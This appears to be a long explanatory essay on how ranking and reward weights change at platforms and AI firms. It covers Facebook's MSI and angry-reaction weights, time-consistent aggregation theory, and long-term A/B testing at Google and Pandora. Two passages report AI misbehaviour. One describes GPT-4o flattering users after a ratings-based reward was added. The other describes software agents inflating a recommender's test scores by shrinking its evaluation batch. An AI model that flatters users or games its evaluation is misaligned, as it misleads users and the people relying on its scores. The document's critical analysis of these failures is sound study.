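During 2017, people on Facebook were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The company responded by changing what it rewarded, using a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". Much of this history is public because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021.

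Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook staff worked out the first set of points in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post in return. The points therefore reflected both what users valued and what would keep them posting.

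In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A substantial comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, more than a close friend's emoji reaction.

When Facebook announced the change in January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but that the change would be good for the business in the long term. Herlihy and colleagues describe a similar designer, who gives up an immediate gain to keep users. The change slowed the decline in comments and had a mostly positive effect on the number of people using Facebook each day.

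Other results were worse. In surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. A memo in November 2018 reported that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish political party's posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the party attributed this to the new ranking.

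Facebook also adjusted the policy for commercial reasons. In April 2018, it found that relying on MSI was reducing daily Android users in India. By the end of September, it had switched 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase visits.

The weight of the "angry" reaction took longer to change. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace its history in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*:

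| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

An employee had asked early on whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab (2021). In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That year, staff proposed reducing the weight of several reactions, but the company rejected a worldwide change because it did not want to treat some emotions differently from others. This position had merit, since anger can also help a protest movement against a corrupt government.

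Further research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook first cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, then set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Staff considered how the weights could be defended publicly, as well as ethics and user research. A planning document from July 2020 records that they consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

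After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. The weight had made the feed worse, apparently without increasing activity. Facebook had three years of experience and a strong interest in keeping its users, but it did not drop the weight sooner.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the focus on anger, because Facebook gave the same extra weight to all five new reactions. Click counts from 2020 support this objection. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at five points each, anger would have produced about 2 billion points a week and love 55 billion. Facebook was rewarding strong reactions in general, and the harm came from the posts where angry reactions were concentrated.

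Facebook also found it hard to give up meaningful social interactions (MSI), a metric it had adopted to keep users. In 2020, staff proposed to stop favoring posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, because early tests of this on civic and health posts had reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but according to an employee's account of the meeting, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

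### How a new reward made ChatGPT flatter its users

The balance between goals can also change when a firm adds a term without changing the existing ones. OpenAI trains ChatGPT, a chatbot rather than a recommender, on several reward signals whose relative weights shape its behavior. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

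OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the primary signal alone favors the candid answer. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and ratings have a weight of 0.4, the totals are 1.00 and 0.96, so training still favors the candid answer. If the weight on ratings rises to 0.6, the totals are 1.10 and 1.14, and training favors the flattering answer even though the primary signal's weight is still 1.

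OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI began to restore the earlier version the next day. In its first public statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It had decided to value user ratings more, which unintentionally rewarded flattery because flattery was one way to earn good ratings.

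### Courting users, then harvesting them

A firm's weights can also change because its bargaining position changes. A young platform has to attract people. As more join, it becomes more useful to each of them, and *Mechanisms of intermediary platforms* (2020) describes how such network effects let platforms grow quickly. Later, users face switching costs, such as the time it takes to learn a new service. Someone who has built up contacts and a viewing history may stay even if the service gets worse.

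Suppose a rival service gives a user 10 points of benefit a month. A new platform has to offer at least 10 to win this user. A year later, the user would lose 24 points by switching. Leaving would then bring the user 120 − 24 = 96 points over the next 12 months, or 8 a month, so the platform can reduce the benefit it provides to 8 points a month without losing the user. It might do this by showing more advertisements.

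The user's effective weight has changed, although the firm has wanted profit all along. When the firm was recruiting, raising the benefit from 9.5 to 10 would have won it a customer. Now, raising it from 8.5 to 9 gains the firm nothing, because the user would have stayed anyway. The firm therefore exploits users only when they are unlikely to leave.

This argument is weaker if users foresee that the service will get worse. If newcomers expect to get 8 points a month for a year instead of 10, they will join only if the platform gives them an extra 24 points at the start, which is as much as it will later take from them. Users lose overall if they don't expect the service to get worse, or if the platform can worsen it by more than they expected.

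Growth also restrains a firm that treats all users alike, because worse service for existing users would deter new ones. Personalized weights remove some of this protection. Pinterest's advertising system already sets a higher minimum revenue for users who have made purchases before. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because advertisers value these users more, so it is not evidence of harvesting. But a system that can set different terms for each user could also be used to identify those who are unlikely to leave and give them worse terms.

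Switching costs vary a good deal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the Keep4o movement among GPT-4o users, cites research that found large differences between online stockbrokers. It also cites an argument that users who cannot take their data elsewhere have less power to negotiate when a service changes. Making data portable would help these users, though the effect on competition depends on the market.

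Some dominant firms never harvest as expected. Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, observes that large Chinese platforms have had thin margins for much of the past decade despite market shares above 60% in their core businesses. In Chen's model, a firm keeps subsidizing users because they bring it value in neighboring markets, for example when a delivery customer also uses the firm's payment service. If this value is large enough, the firm prices below cost forever and "there is no recoupment phase".

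However, Chen finds that the subsidies still reduce welfare over time, because firms spend capital on them instead of on innovation. The model is also about prices, whereas a social media feed is usually free from the start. A firm can therefore exploit its users through advertisements or lower quality while the price stays at zero.

Facebook doesn't fit the simple sequence either. It made its largest change to the weights when it feared losing users, and the damage its researchers documented came from an attempt to win back their participation. A firm can harm users even while it is trying to keep them, if it relies on the wrong signals to do so.

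### Telling correction from drift

A correction brings results back towards a goal the firm already had, while drift moves the system away from that goal, whether or not anyone intended it. An outsider can't tell them apart from a list of past weights alone. In the ACT example, a weight fell to zero while the goal stayed the same, and in the ChatGPT example, the goal lost influence although its weight stayed the same. The outsider also needs to know what the firm was aiming for and what users received. X didn't publish even the weights for the first seven months of 2026.

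If a firm published its guardrails, an outsider could check whether the results stayed near them as the weights changed. Corrections should also go in both directions, since a weight the firm raised to make up for a weak model should fall when the model improves. Such corrections would not explain a weight on advertising revenue that only rises.

A rise in the firm's own target metric doesn't prove that the recommendations have improved, because a system can raise it by the wrong means. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which software agents redesign a recommender. The agents found they could raise its test scores by cutting the batch, the number of examples it processed at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000. The recommender had to pick the right item out of all those in the batch, so a smaller batch made the test easier without making the recommendations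 better. Engineers noticed and reversed the change.

A better check uses a measure that the system isn't optimizing. Facebook had one in the summer of 2018, when its surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse even as the new metric was doing well. A firm could also keep a random group of users on the old weights for a year, then survey them and users on the new weights. If the new weights are a correction, users who have them should be at least as satisfied as those who don't.

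Written reasons help explain a change in weights if they date from before it. Facebook's planning documents record both the research on angry reactions and the question of what the company could defend in public, but outsiders saw them only because an employee disclosed them. OpenAI explained its mistake within about a week and admitted that its release notes had contained too little information about the update.

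If a platform is harvesting, people who would find it hard to leave should get worse terms than similar people who could leave easily. Comparing old and new accounts is a weak test, because the platform also knows more about its long-standing users and may show them different things for that reason. A change in the law would provide a better test. If a government required platforms to let people take their contacts and history elsewhere, and a platform then showed its long-standing users fewer advertisements, the earlier number of advertisements probably depended on how hard it was for those users to leave.

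## Can a consistent designer keep the weights fixed?

Firms have changed their weights to suit a new prediction model, to win users back and to undo mistakes. Even a designer with perfect models and settled goals may have to change its weights if the parties it serves differ in patience or disagree about what will happen.

A designer is consistent if it still wants to follow its plan when the time comes to carry it out. The plan may depend on what the designer learns along the way, but the designer does not change its mind merely because time has passed.

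### Work, play and procrastination

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so tomorrow's play counts half as much as today's. A day of work is worth only 0.3, but its discount factor is 0.9. The agent gives work and play equal weight and adds up their discounted values:

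| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent gives work and play equal weight again tomorrow, the same table applies and it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

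Pitis asks whether any way of combining several parties' preferences avoids this trap while meeting four conditions:

1. The designer, like each party, ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
2. What the designer wants today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow.
3. If every party is indifferent between two prospects, so is the designer.
4. The method works for any set of preferences, and every party can affect the result.

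Condition 3 is the version of unanimity that permits negative weights. Pitis chose it so that a designer could, for example, treat a sociopath's preference for a prospect as a reason against it.

No designer can meet all four conditions if its preferences depend only on the current situation. By Harsanyi's theorem, a designer that met them would have to maximize a weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose a decision about tomorrow would give one party a gain of *x* and another a gain of *y*, either of which may be negative. Today the designer values the decision at $w_1\gamma_1x+w_2\gamma_2y$. Tomorrow it will value the decision at $w_1x+w_2y$, and its own discount factor γ can only scale that whole sum. The two valuations agree for every *x* and *y* only if the parties' discount factors, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, both equal γ.

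The way out is to let the weights change:

$$w_i(t+1)=w_i(t)\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma}$$

The parties' relative weights change because the designer multiplies each party's weight by that party's own discount factor at every step. γ is the same for everyone, so it doesn't affect the relative weights. In the example, play has a weight of 0.5 on the second day and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

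The combined reward now depends on history, because a day of play adds less to the total on the second day than on the first. Pitis calls such rewards non-Markovian. If the discount factors are constant, the only part of the history that matters is how much time has passed. Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on events, which makes the weights depend on events too. Even then, the designer needs to store only one running number for each party.

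### Users and quarterly revenue

Suppose a platform starts with equal weights on user welfare and revenue. It discounts user welfare by a factor of 0.99 per quarter and revenue by 0.90, perhaps because its investors want results soon. The ratio of the discount factors is 1.1, so the weight on user welfare should grow by 10% a quarter relative to the weight on revenue. User welfare's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 62% after five quarters, 72% after ten and about 87% after 20.

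Shifting the weights lets the designer serve the more steeply discounted interest early, when each point adds most to its total. Suppose that each quarter the platform can advertise heavily, which brings 1 point of revenue and nothing for users, or lightly, which brings users 0.8 points and no revenue. If it alternates, starting with a heavy quarter, the discounted totals are 5.3 for revenue and 39.8 for users. If it advertises heavily for eight quarters and lightly from then on, both totals are higher, at 5.7 and 73.8.

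With equal starting weights, the best plan is to advertise heavily for three quarters and lightly from then on. In the fourth quarter, light advertising adds 0.8 × 0.99³ = 0.78 to the designer's total, compared with 0.9³ = 0.73 for heavy advertising. The plan is worth 80.3 points.

Now suppose the designer goes back to equal weights every quarter. One point of revenue today always beats 0.8 points for users today, so it advertises heavily and plans to switch in three quarters. It makes the same plan every quarter, so it never switches. By its original reckoning, the designer ends up with 10 points, when it would have had 80 if it had never advertised heavily.

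This designer makes the same choices as a completely myopic one, even though it values a benefit to users ten years away at two-thirds of the same benefit today. Its plans are far-sighted, but it never carries them out. Each return to equal weights cancels the shift in weights that the plan relied on, so an outsider who saw only the weights would see them stay constant.

Fixed weights would be consistent if the designer applied a single discount factor to everybody, as the objective *J* does with its γ. But a single factor misrepresents at least one party's patience, and consistency alone would not help users here. A designer who weighted revenue and user welfare equally and discounted them at the same rate would plan to advertise heavily forever.

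### What economists have found about groups

Economists have studied the same difficulty in households, companies and governments. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple who decide jointly by adding their utilities. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5, and Patience has one of 0.8. If they can each have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because their total is 20, against 19.5 for waiting. If the choice is between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after, they prefer to wait, by 13.35 to 13, but when tomorrow comes they switch to taking the 10 immediately.

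Jackson and Yariv prove that when people who differ in patience share a stream of benefits, any rule that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything is time-inconsistent. A group that uses a weighted sum has a present bias, meaning it is less patient about the immediate future than about the distant future. Voting would not solve this problem for a board of directors, since majorities may prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

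In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) also asked people to choose on behalf of groups. Three quarters of these people showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem assumes, largely implicitly, that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without that assumption, a group can be consistent if its weights follow the rule that Pitis later derived. If Constantine's weight is 0.5 on the second day and Patience's is 0.8, they still prefer to wait, by 13.35 to 13. Millner and Heal also question the laboratory result, because the participants made one-off choices and never had a chance to revise a plan, so nobody knows whether they would have kept to it.

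Some evidence suggests that real groups manage to be consistent. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues strongly rejected fixed weights with a common discount factor and found considerable support for weights that shift with each member's patience.

In one sense, the weights in a consistent plan do stay fixed. Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility, counted from the start of the plan. But an impatient person's lifetime utility depends less on the years that remain than a patient person's does, so the weights on future utility have to change. This applies to a ranking formula, because it weights future utility.

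Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same rule from a model of economic growth in which a group pools its capital and decides each period how much to consume and how much to invest. The rule follows from the efficient choice of saving and is not imposed on the weights. The group's discount factor is the weighted average of its members' factors, so the group becomes more patient over time. In the platform example, the average rises from 0.945 to about 0.978 after 20 quarters. Under this rule, a weight of zero stays at zero.

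### Parties who disagree about the facts

Beliefs can shift the weights even when everyone is equally patient. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the color. A robot with fixed weights can't make the cake's recipient depend on its color in this way. With equal weights it would halve the cake whatever its color, and if it favored Alice enough to give her all of a red cake, it would never give Bob all of a green one.

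Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. It judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed:

$$w_i(t)\propto w_i(0)\,P_i(\text{observations up to } t)$$

Suppose the staff who represent users at a platform think there is a 60% chance that extra advertising will drive people away, and the sales staff think there is a 30% chance. The two sides start with equal weights. If people leave, the users' side gets 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds of the weight. If people stay, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, and the users' side gets 36%. Beforehand, each side expects its own share to average about 55%, so both have a reason to agree to this arrangement.

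If both sides had put the chance at 60%, the designer would multiply both weights by the same number, and each side's share of the total weight would not change. The weights therefore stay fixed, as in Harsanyi, if the two sides share the same beliefs and are equally patient.

This bet, like the duel that both men want, is a case of "spurious unanimity". It produces 30 points in total whatever the color, while halving the cake produces 40. If the two colors are in fact equally likely, each of them can expect only 15 points from the bet. Pitis similarly objects that a designer who knows more than the parties will get worse results by relying on their beliefs, and suggests trying to agree on one set of probabilities.

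Critch and Russell assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This assumption fits a platform and its users poorly, because the platform has far more data on how its feed affects people. Users who underestimate how compulsive a feed is would lose weight in the objective each time the firm predicted their behavior better than they did, even though they need protection in exactly those cases.

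The parties may also have a reason to misreport their beliefs to gain influence, as Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work. Critch also warns that Pareto optimality is not enough for a fair agreement, since a machine that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto optimal.

When parties differ in both patience and beliefs, the effects multiply. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, derive this for traders in a market. Say that some event happens in half of all quarters, as the sales staff believe, and that the discount factors are again 0.99 for users and 0.90 for revenue. If the users' side puts the chance at 60%, then over two quarters in which the event happens once, its relative weight changes by a factor of

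$$1.1^2\times\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.5\times0.5}\approx1.16$$

The users' side's share grows despite its worse forecasts. If it instead puts the chance at 80%, the factor is about 0.77, and its share eventually shrinks to almost nothing. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine which traders survive in the long run.

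### Should the most patient party take over?

If the parties share the same beliefs, the most patient party's share of the weight approaches 100% over time, even if that party is only slightly more patient than the others. In growth models where people consume from a common stock of capital, everyone else eventually starves, as Pakhnin (2021) puts it in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*. Pakhnin thinks this makes Pareto optimality a doubtful goal for people who differ in patience.

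The speed of the takeover depends on the gap between the discount factors, though. With quarterly factors of 0.99 and 0.90, the patient side reaches 87% in five years. With 0.990 and 0.989, reaching 87% takes more than 470 years, which is longer than any platform plans ahead.

Millner and Heal defend the shift with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each of them half. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with fixed weights would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make their amounts equal again. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

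The same defense works for a platform whose investors took large revenues early and now have a small weight. But the theorem doesn't require users to be the more patient party. If user welfare has a discount factor of 0.90 and revenue has 0.99, the users' share of the weight falls to 13% after 20 quarters. That might be fair to people who really wanted their benefits early and got them. It would be hard to defend if the firm had estimated their patience from impulsive clicks.

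Pitis also argues against following the rule forever, because the preferences of the first period would then determine everything later. One of his alternatives is to reset the weights only every *N* steps. The agent in the example would then play once every *N* days and work the rest of the time.

Pitis's other alternative, historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. If the platform uses 90% inherited and 10% fresh weights, and its own discount factor is 0.99, the users' share levels off at about 65% instead of approaching 100%. Pitis tried the same mixture on a version of the work example in which the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. The first day's planner still got 97% of the value it would have had with complete control.

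### Users who arrive later

The twins were both there from the start, whereas a platform's users come and go. Millner and Heal describe a formula for people whose lives overlap. Each person gets an entry weight on arrival, and the designer then multiplies it by that person's own discount factor every period. The plan is consistent if the designer has settled all the entry weights in advance, including those for people who haven't joined yet.

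Entry weights strongly affect how a consistent designer treats new users relative to old ones. Suppose everyone enters with a weight of 1 and has a quarterly discount factor of 0.9. Someone who joined 20 quarters ago now has a weight of 0.12, so a newcomer counts for about eight times as much. The designer would treat new users much better than old ones, and to an outsider this would look like a firm that courts people and then exploits them. If the entry weight for newcomers also falls by 10% each quarter, old and new users have equal weights at any given time. The formula permits both, and Millner and Heal treat the entry weights as an ethical choice.

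Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a nation that discovers oil and whose citizens decide in each period how much to extract. Each generation has its own opinion about how much the future matters, and earlier generations are no longer there to object. Millner and Heal find it plausible that each generation would actually start afresh with the same weights, even though this makes the nation's plans inconsistent. A firm that replaces its managers every few years may be more like this nation than like the twins.

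### Keeping to the schedule

By the fourth quarter of the advertising plan, investors have had their three heavy quarters and would do better if the firm went back to equal weights. Bets create the same temptation to back out, and Critch and Russell note that their arrangement works only if the parties still uphold it once they know who has won. Most users can't see the weights, so they are badly placed to insist that the firm keep to the plan.

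Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups must either bind themselves or expect to reverse their decisions. Pakhnin describes a third possibility, a planner that can't make binding commitments but foresees its own reversals and picks the best plan it will follow. In Drugeon and Wigniolle's model of such a planner, two people who differ only in patience and have equal weights consume equal amounts at every date. Neither starves, but they lose the benefit of letting the impatient one consume early.

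In the advertising example, foresight doesn't help if each quarter's managers take their successors' choices as given. Whatever they do now, the next managers will face the same options and advertise heavily. The firm would have to restrict those options in advance, for instance by signing contracts with advertisers that cap the number of advertisements from the fourth quarter on.

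## When does a long horizon make exploiting users unprofitable?

A firm that can hold itself to a long-term plan may still plan to exploit its users. Herlihy and colleagues expect a long horizon to discourage this. Their argument applies even if the firm doesn't care about its users, provided that the future visits it would lose are worth more than what it would gain by exploiting them. We can calculate when this condition holds.

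### What a departing user costs

Suppose a user yields *v* per period, for example in advertising revenue, and returns in the next period with probability *r*. The designer's discount factor, γ in the general objective, is here *d*. The user's expected value to the designer, including the present period, is

$$V=v+drv+(dr)^2v+\dots=\frac{v}{1-dr}$$

Now the designer can make a one-time gain *g* through an action that lowers the chance of a return from *r* to *r* − *x*. A returning user would be worth *V* one period from now, so the expected loss is *dxV*. The action is unprofitable when

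$$g<\frac{d\,x\,v}{1-dr}$$

Suppose a user yields 1 point a week and has a 98% chance of returning each week, and an action would lower this chance to 97% once. If the weekly discount factor *d* is 0.99, the user is worth 33.6 points, and the designer should refuse the action if it gains less than 0.33 points. If *d* is 0.90, the user is worth 8.5 points and the threshold falls to 0.08. For a myopic designer, with *d* = 0, the threshold is zero.

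The threshold also depends on how long users would have stayed anyway:

| Chance of returning | *d* = 0.90 | *d* = 0.99 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10 |

If a tenth of users leave every week regardless of how they are treated, even a designer that doesn't discount the future has little reason to treat them well. Patience matters most when users are loyal but would leave if the service mistreated them.

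The threshold is the same if the designer repeats the action every period, with *g* as the gain and *x* as the drop in retention each time. It rises if users who leave prompt others to leave. For example, if each departure leads to 0.5 more departures on average, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

For this reasoning to protect users, four things have to be true:

1. Users notice the harm. If they don't, *x* is zero and every gain is profitable.
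2. They can leave. Someone whose friends are all on the service may notice the harm and stay.
3. The designer measures the loss. If its tests detect a third of the true drop in retention, it will put the threshold at 0.11 instead of 0.33, and accept a gain of 0.2 that loses money.
4. The people who decide are patient. Shareholders may have a *d* of 0.99, but a manager who expects to change jobs soon may act as if it were 0.90, and would also accept the gain of 0.2.

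The condition does not depend on how much the user loses. If an action lowers retention by only 0.2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.07. An action that brings the designer 0.1 is then profitable, even if it makes the user 10 points worse off.

### Reputation and repeat purchase

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler published a well-known version of this argument in 1981, about sellers of goods whose quality buyers can judge only after paying. Such a seller can cheat once by selling a bad product at the price of a good one, but it then loses its customers. It stays honest if the profit on future sales is worth more than the money it would save by cheating.

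Suppose a bakery earns $1 on each weekly visit and could save $5 by using bad ingredients once. If its customer always returns unless cheated, and *d* is 0.99, the future visits are worth $99, so the bakery stays honest. If it earns only 4 cents a visit, they are worth $3.96, which is less than the $5 it would save, so it cheats. Klein and Leffler concluded that the price of a good product has to stay above its cost, because a seller who makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when customers leave.

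A large platform earns a good deal from each user, so by this reasoning it has much to lose. But in Klein and Leffler's model, all buyers discover the bad product and stop buying, so *x* equals 1, whereas a slightly worse feed might lower retention by a fraction of a percentage point. The bakery's customers can also warn each other about the bread, while people with personalized feeds see different things and may not know that others share their complaint. Market power raises the profit at stake but leaves users with fewer places to go.

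### Why ordinary tests miss slow losses

Even a patient firm has to estimate *x*, and most of its experiments are too short for that. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Tests typically last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organizations found that most last two weeks or less. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially at that rate, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

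Small losses are also hard to tell apart from chance. By a standard rule of thumb, a test needs about 310,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in retention from 98% to 97.9%. To detect a fall to 97.99%, it needs about 31 million. A platform that makes 100 changes that each cause the smaller fall loses a percentage point of retention, even though each test may have detected no loss. This could easily happen, because large platforms run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year.

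Short tests also overrepresent the most active users. They exclude people who don't visit during the test, who may be the closest to leaving.

Sometimes the loss is slow enough that a harmful change looks good at first. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality rules, including those against clickbait and pages that exist only to show ads. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active overall. YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks. By three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, a designer who judged the change by its later results would have chosen the option that was better for users.

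Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and overrepresented in published accounts because they are interesting. Microsoft once looked for a test whose result was statistically significant in one direction and later significant in the other, and found none. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, and that firms tend to reserve long experiments for their most important changes.

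A firm can also make the wrong decision when a test gets the direction of an effect right but underestimates its eventual size. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue per hour by 2%, and a month-long test finds that people listen 1% less, so revenue appears to rise by about 1%. If listening eventually falls by 3%, revenue falls by about 1%.

### Google's lasting and fresh exposure

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether seeing many poor ads makes people less willing to click on later ones, an effect it called "ads blindness". Running a longer test was not enough, because the immediate effect of showing more ads also varies with the season and with other updates, which can hide the smaller change in users' habits.

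Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One is to end the test by showing both groups the same ads. Any difference that remains between the groups must come from what they saw earlier, but getting this result takes months.

The other compares users who have seen the new advertising for a long time with users who are seeing it fresh. One group sees it every day. Each day, Google also draws a random group from a large pool that normally sees the old advertising, and shows it the new advertising for that day only. Both groups see the same thing that day, so a difference in their clicks reflects what each group has become used to. Google can follow the difference as it grows.

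The team tested this with ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. People's willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of what they had seen, approaching a new level roughly exponentially. In an invented example, extra advertisements raise revenue by 20% at first, but users eventually become 25% less willing to click, with a time constant of 60 days. At the end of a two-week test, revenue would be up by 14%. The gain disappears after about 66 days, and revenue eventually settles 10% lower than before the change.

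In 2011, Google changed its auction to account for an advertisement's long-term effect, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) trace ads blindness to irrelevant advertisements and to the poor pages that advertisements lead to.

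This is a very strong case for patience, though Google's staff give no revenue figures for the cut. The loss they measured was in clicks rather than departures, so the argument also covers users who stay but click less. In the earlier example, the designer loses 0.33 points if what a user yields falls permanently by 1%, about the same as from a one-time drop of one percentage point in retention. Users can therefore penalize a firm without leaving, by ignoring what it wants them to click. But this works only when harm makes people click less, so it gives a platform no reason to remove posts that make people angry and keep them clicking.

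### Pandora's 21-month trial

The internet radio service Pandora measured how listeners respond to advertising over a much longer period, from June 2014 to April 2016. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analyze the results for almost 35 million people. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had three, four or six breaks an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements in each. Another 10% of listeners kept the existing schedule. Pandora could not always fill the breaks, so people heard fewer advertisements than it had scheduled:

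| Group | Advertisements per hour | Listening in the final month | Days active in the final month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest advertisements | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 |
| Existing schedule | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most advertisements | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

In the last two columns, the existing schedule equals 100. Across all groups, each additional advertisement per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Listeners responded mainly to the total number of advertisements, but slightly preferred short, frequent breaks to long ones.

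Listeners' response to advertising grew for a year and mostly leveled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and by 0.07% at the end, so a test of a month or two could have found only a third of the effect. About 40% of the eventual drop came from people who no longer listened at all in the final month, and another 42% from people who listened on fewer days. Those who started a session listened for nearly as long as before, so a firm that watched only session length would have missed most of the loss.

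Pandora could not have learned this from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to listeners on the existing schedule and estimated that each additional advertisement reduced listening by between 3.5% and 11.5%. These estimates were too high, probably in part because Pandora limits how often a person hears the same advertisement. People who listen for many hours run out of advertisements, which makes it seem that fewer advertisements cause more listening. This particular error would have made Pandora more cautious about adding advertisements than it needed to be.

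### Predicting the long run from early signs

A firm can't run a 21-month trial of every change, so it may try to predict the long-term effect from early behavior. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes the surrogate index, a common way to do this:

1. In past data, fit a function that predicts a long-term outcome, such as days active over six months, from behavior in the first weeks.
2. Apply the function to each person in a new short test.
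3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the change with the average for those who did not.

Suppose in past data, each extra active day in the first week goes with five more active days over six months. If a new design lowers first-week activity from 4 days to 3.9, the index predicts a loss of half an active day over six months.

The method needs two assumptions. Surrogacy means the change affects the long-term outcome only through the early behavior the firm measured. Comparability means early and later behavior are related in the same way in the new test as in the old data. Extra advertising can violate surrogacy if people keep using the service out of habit for a few weeks and then lose interest. A permanent change to a service poses a more general problem because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

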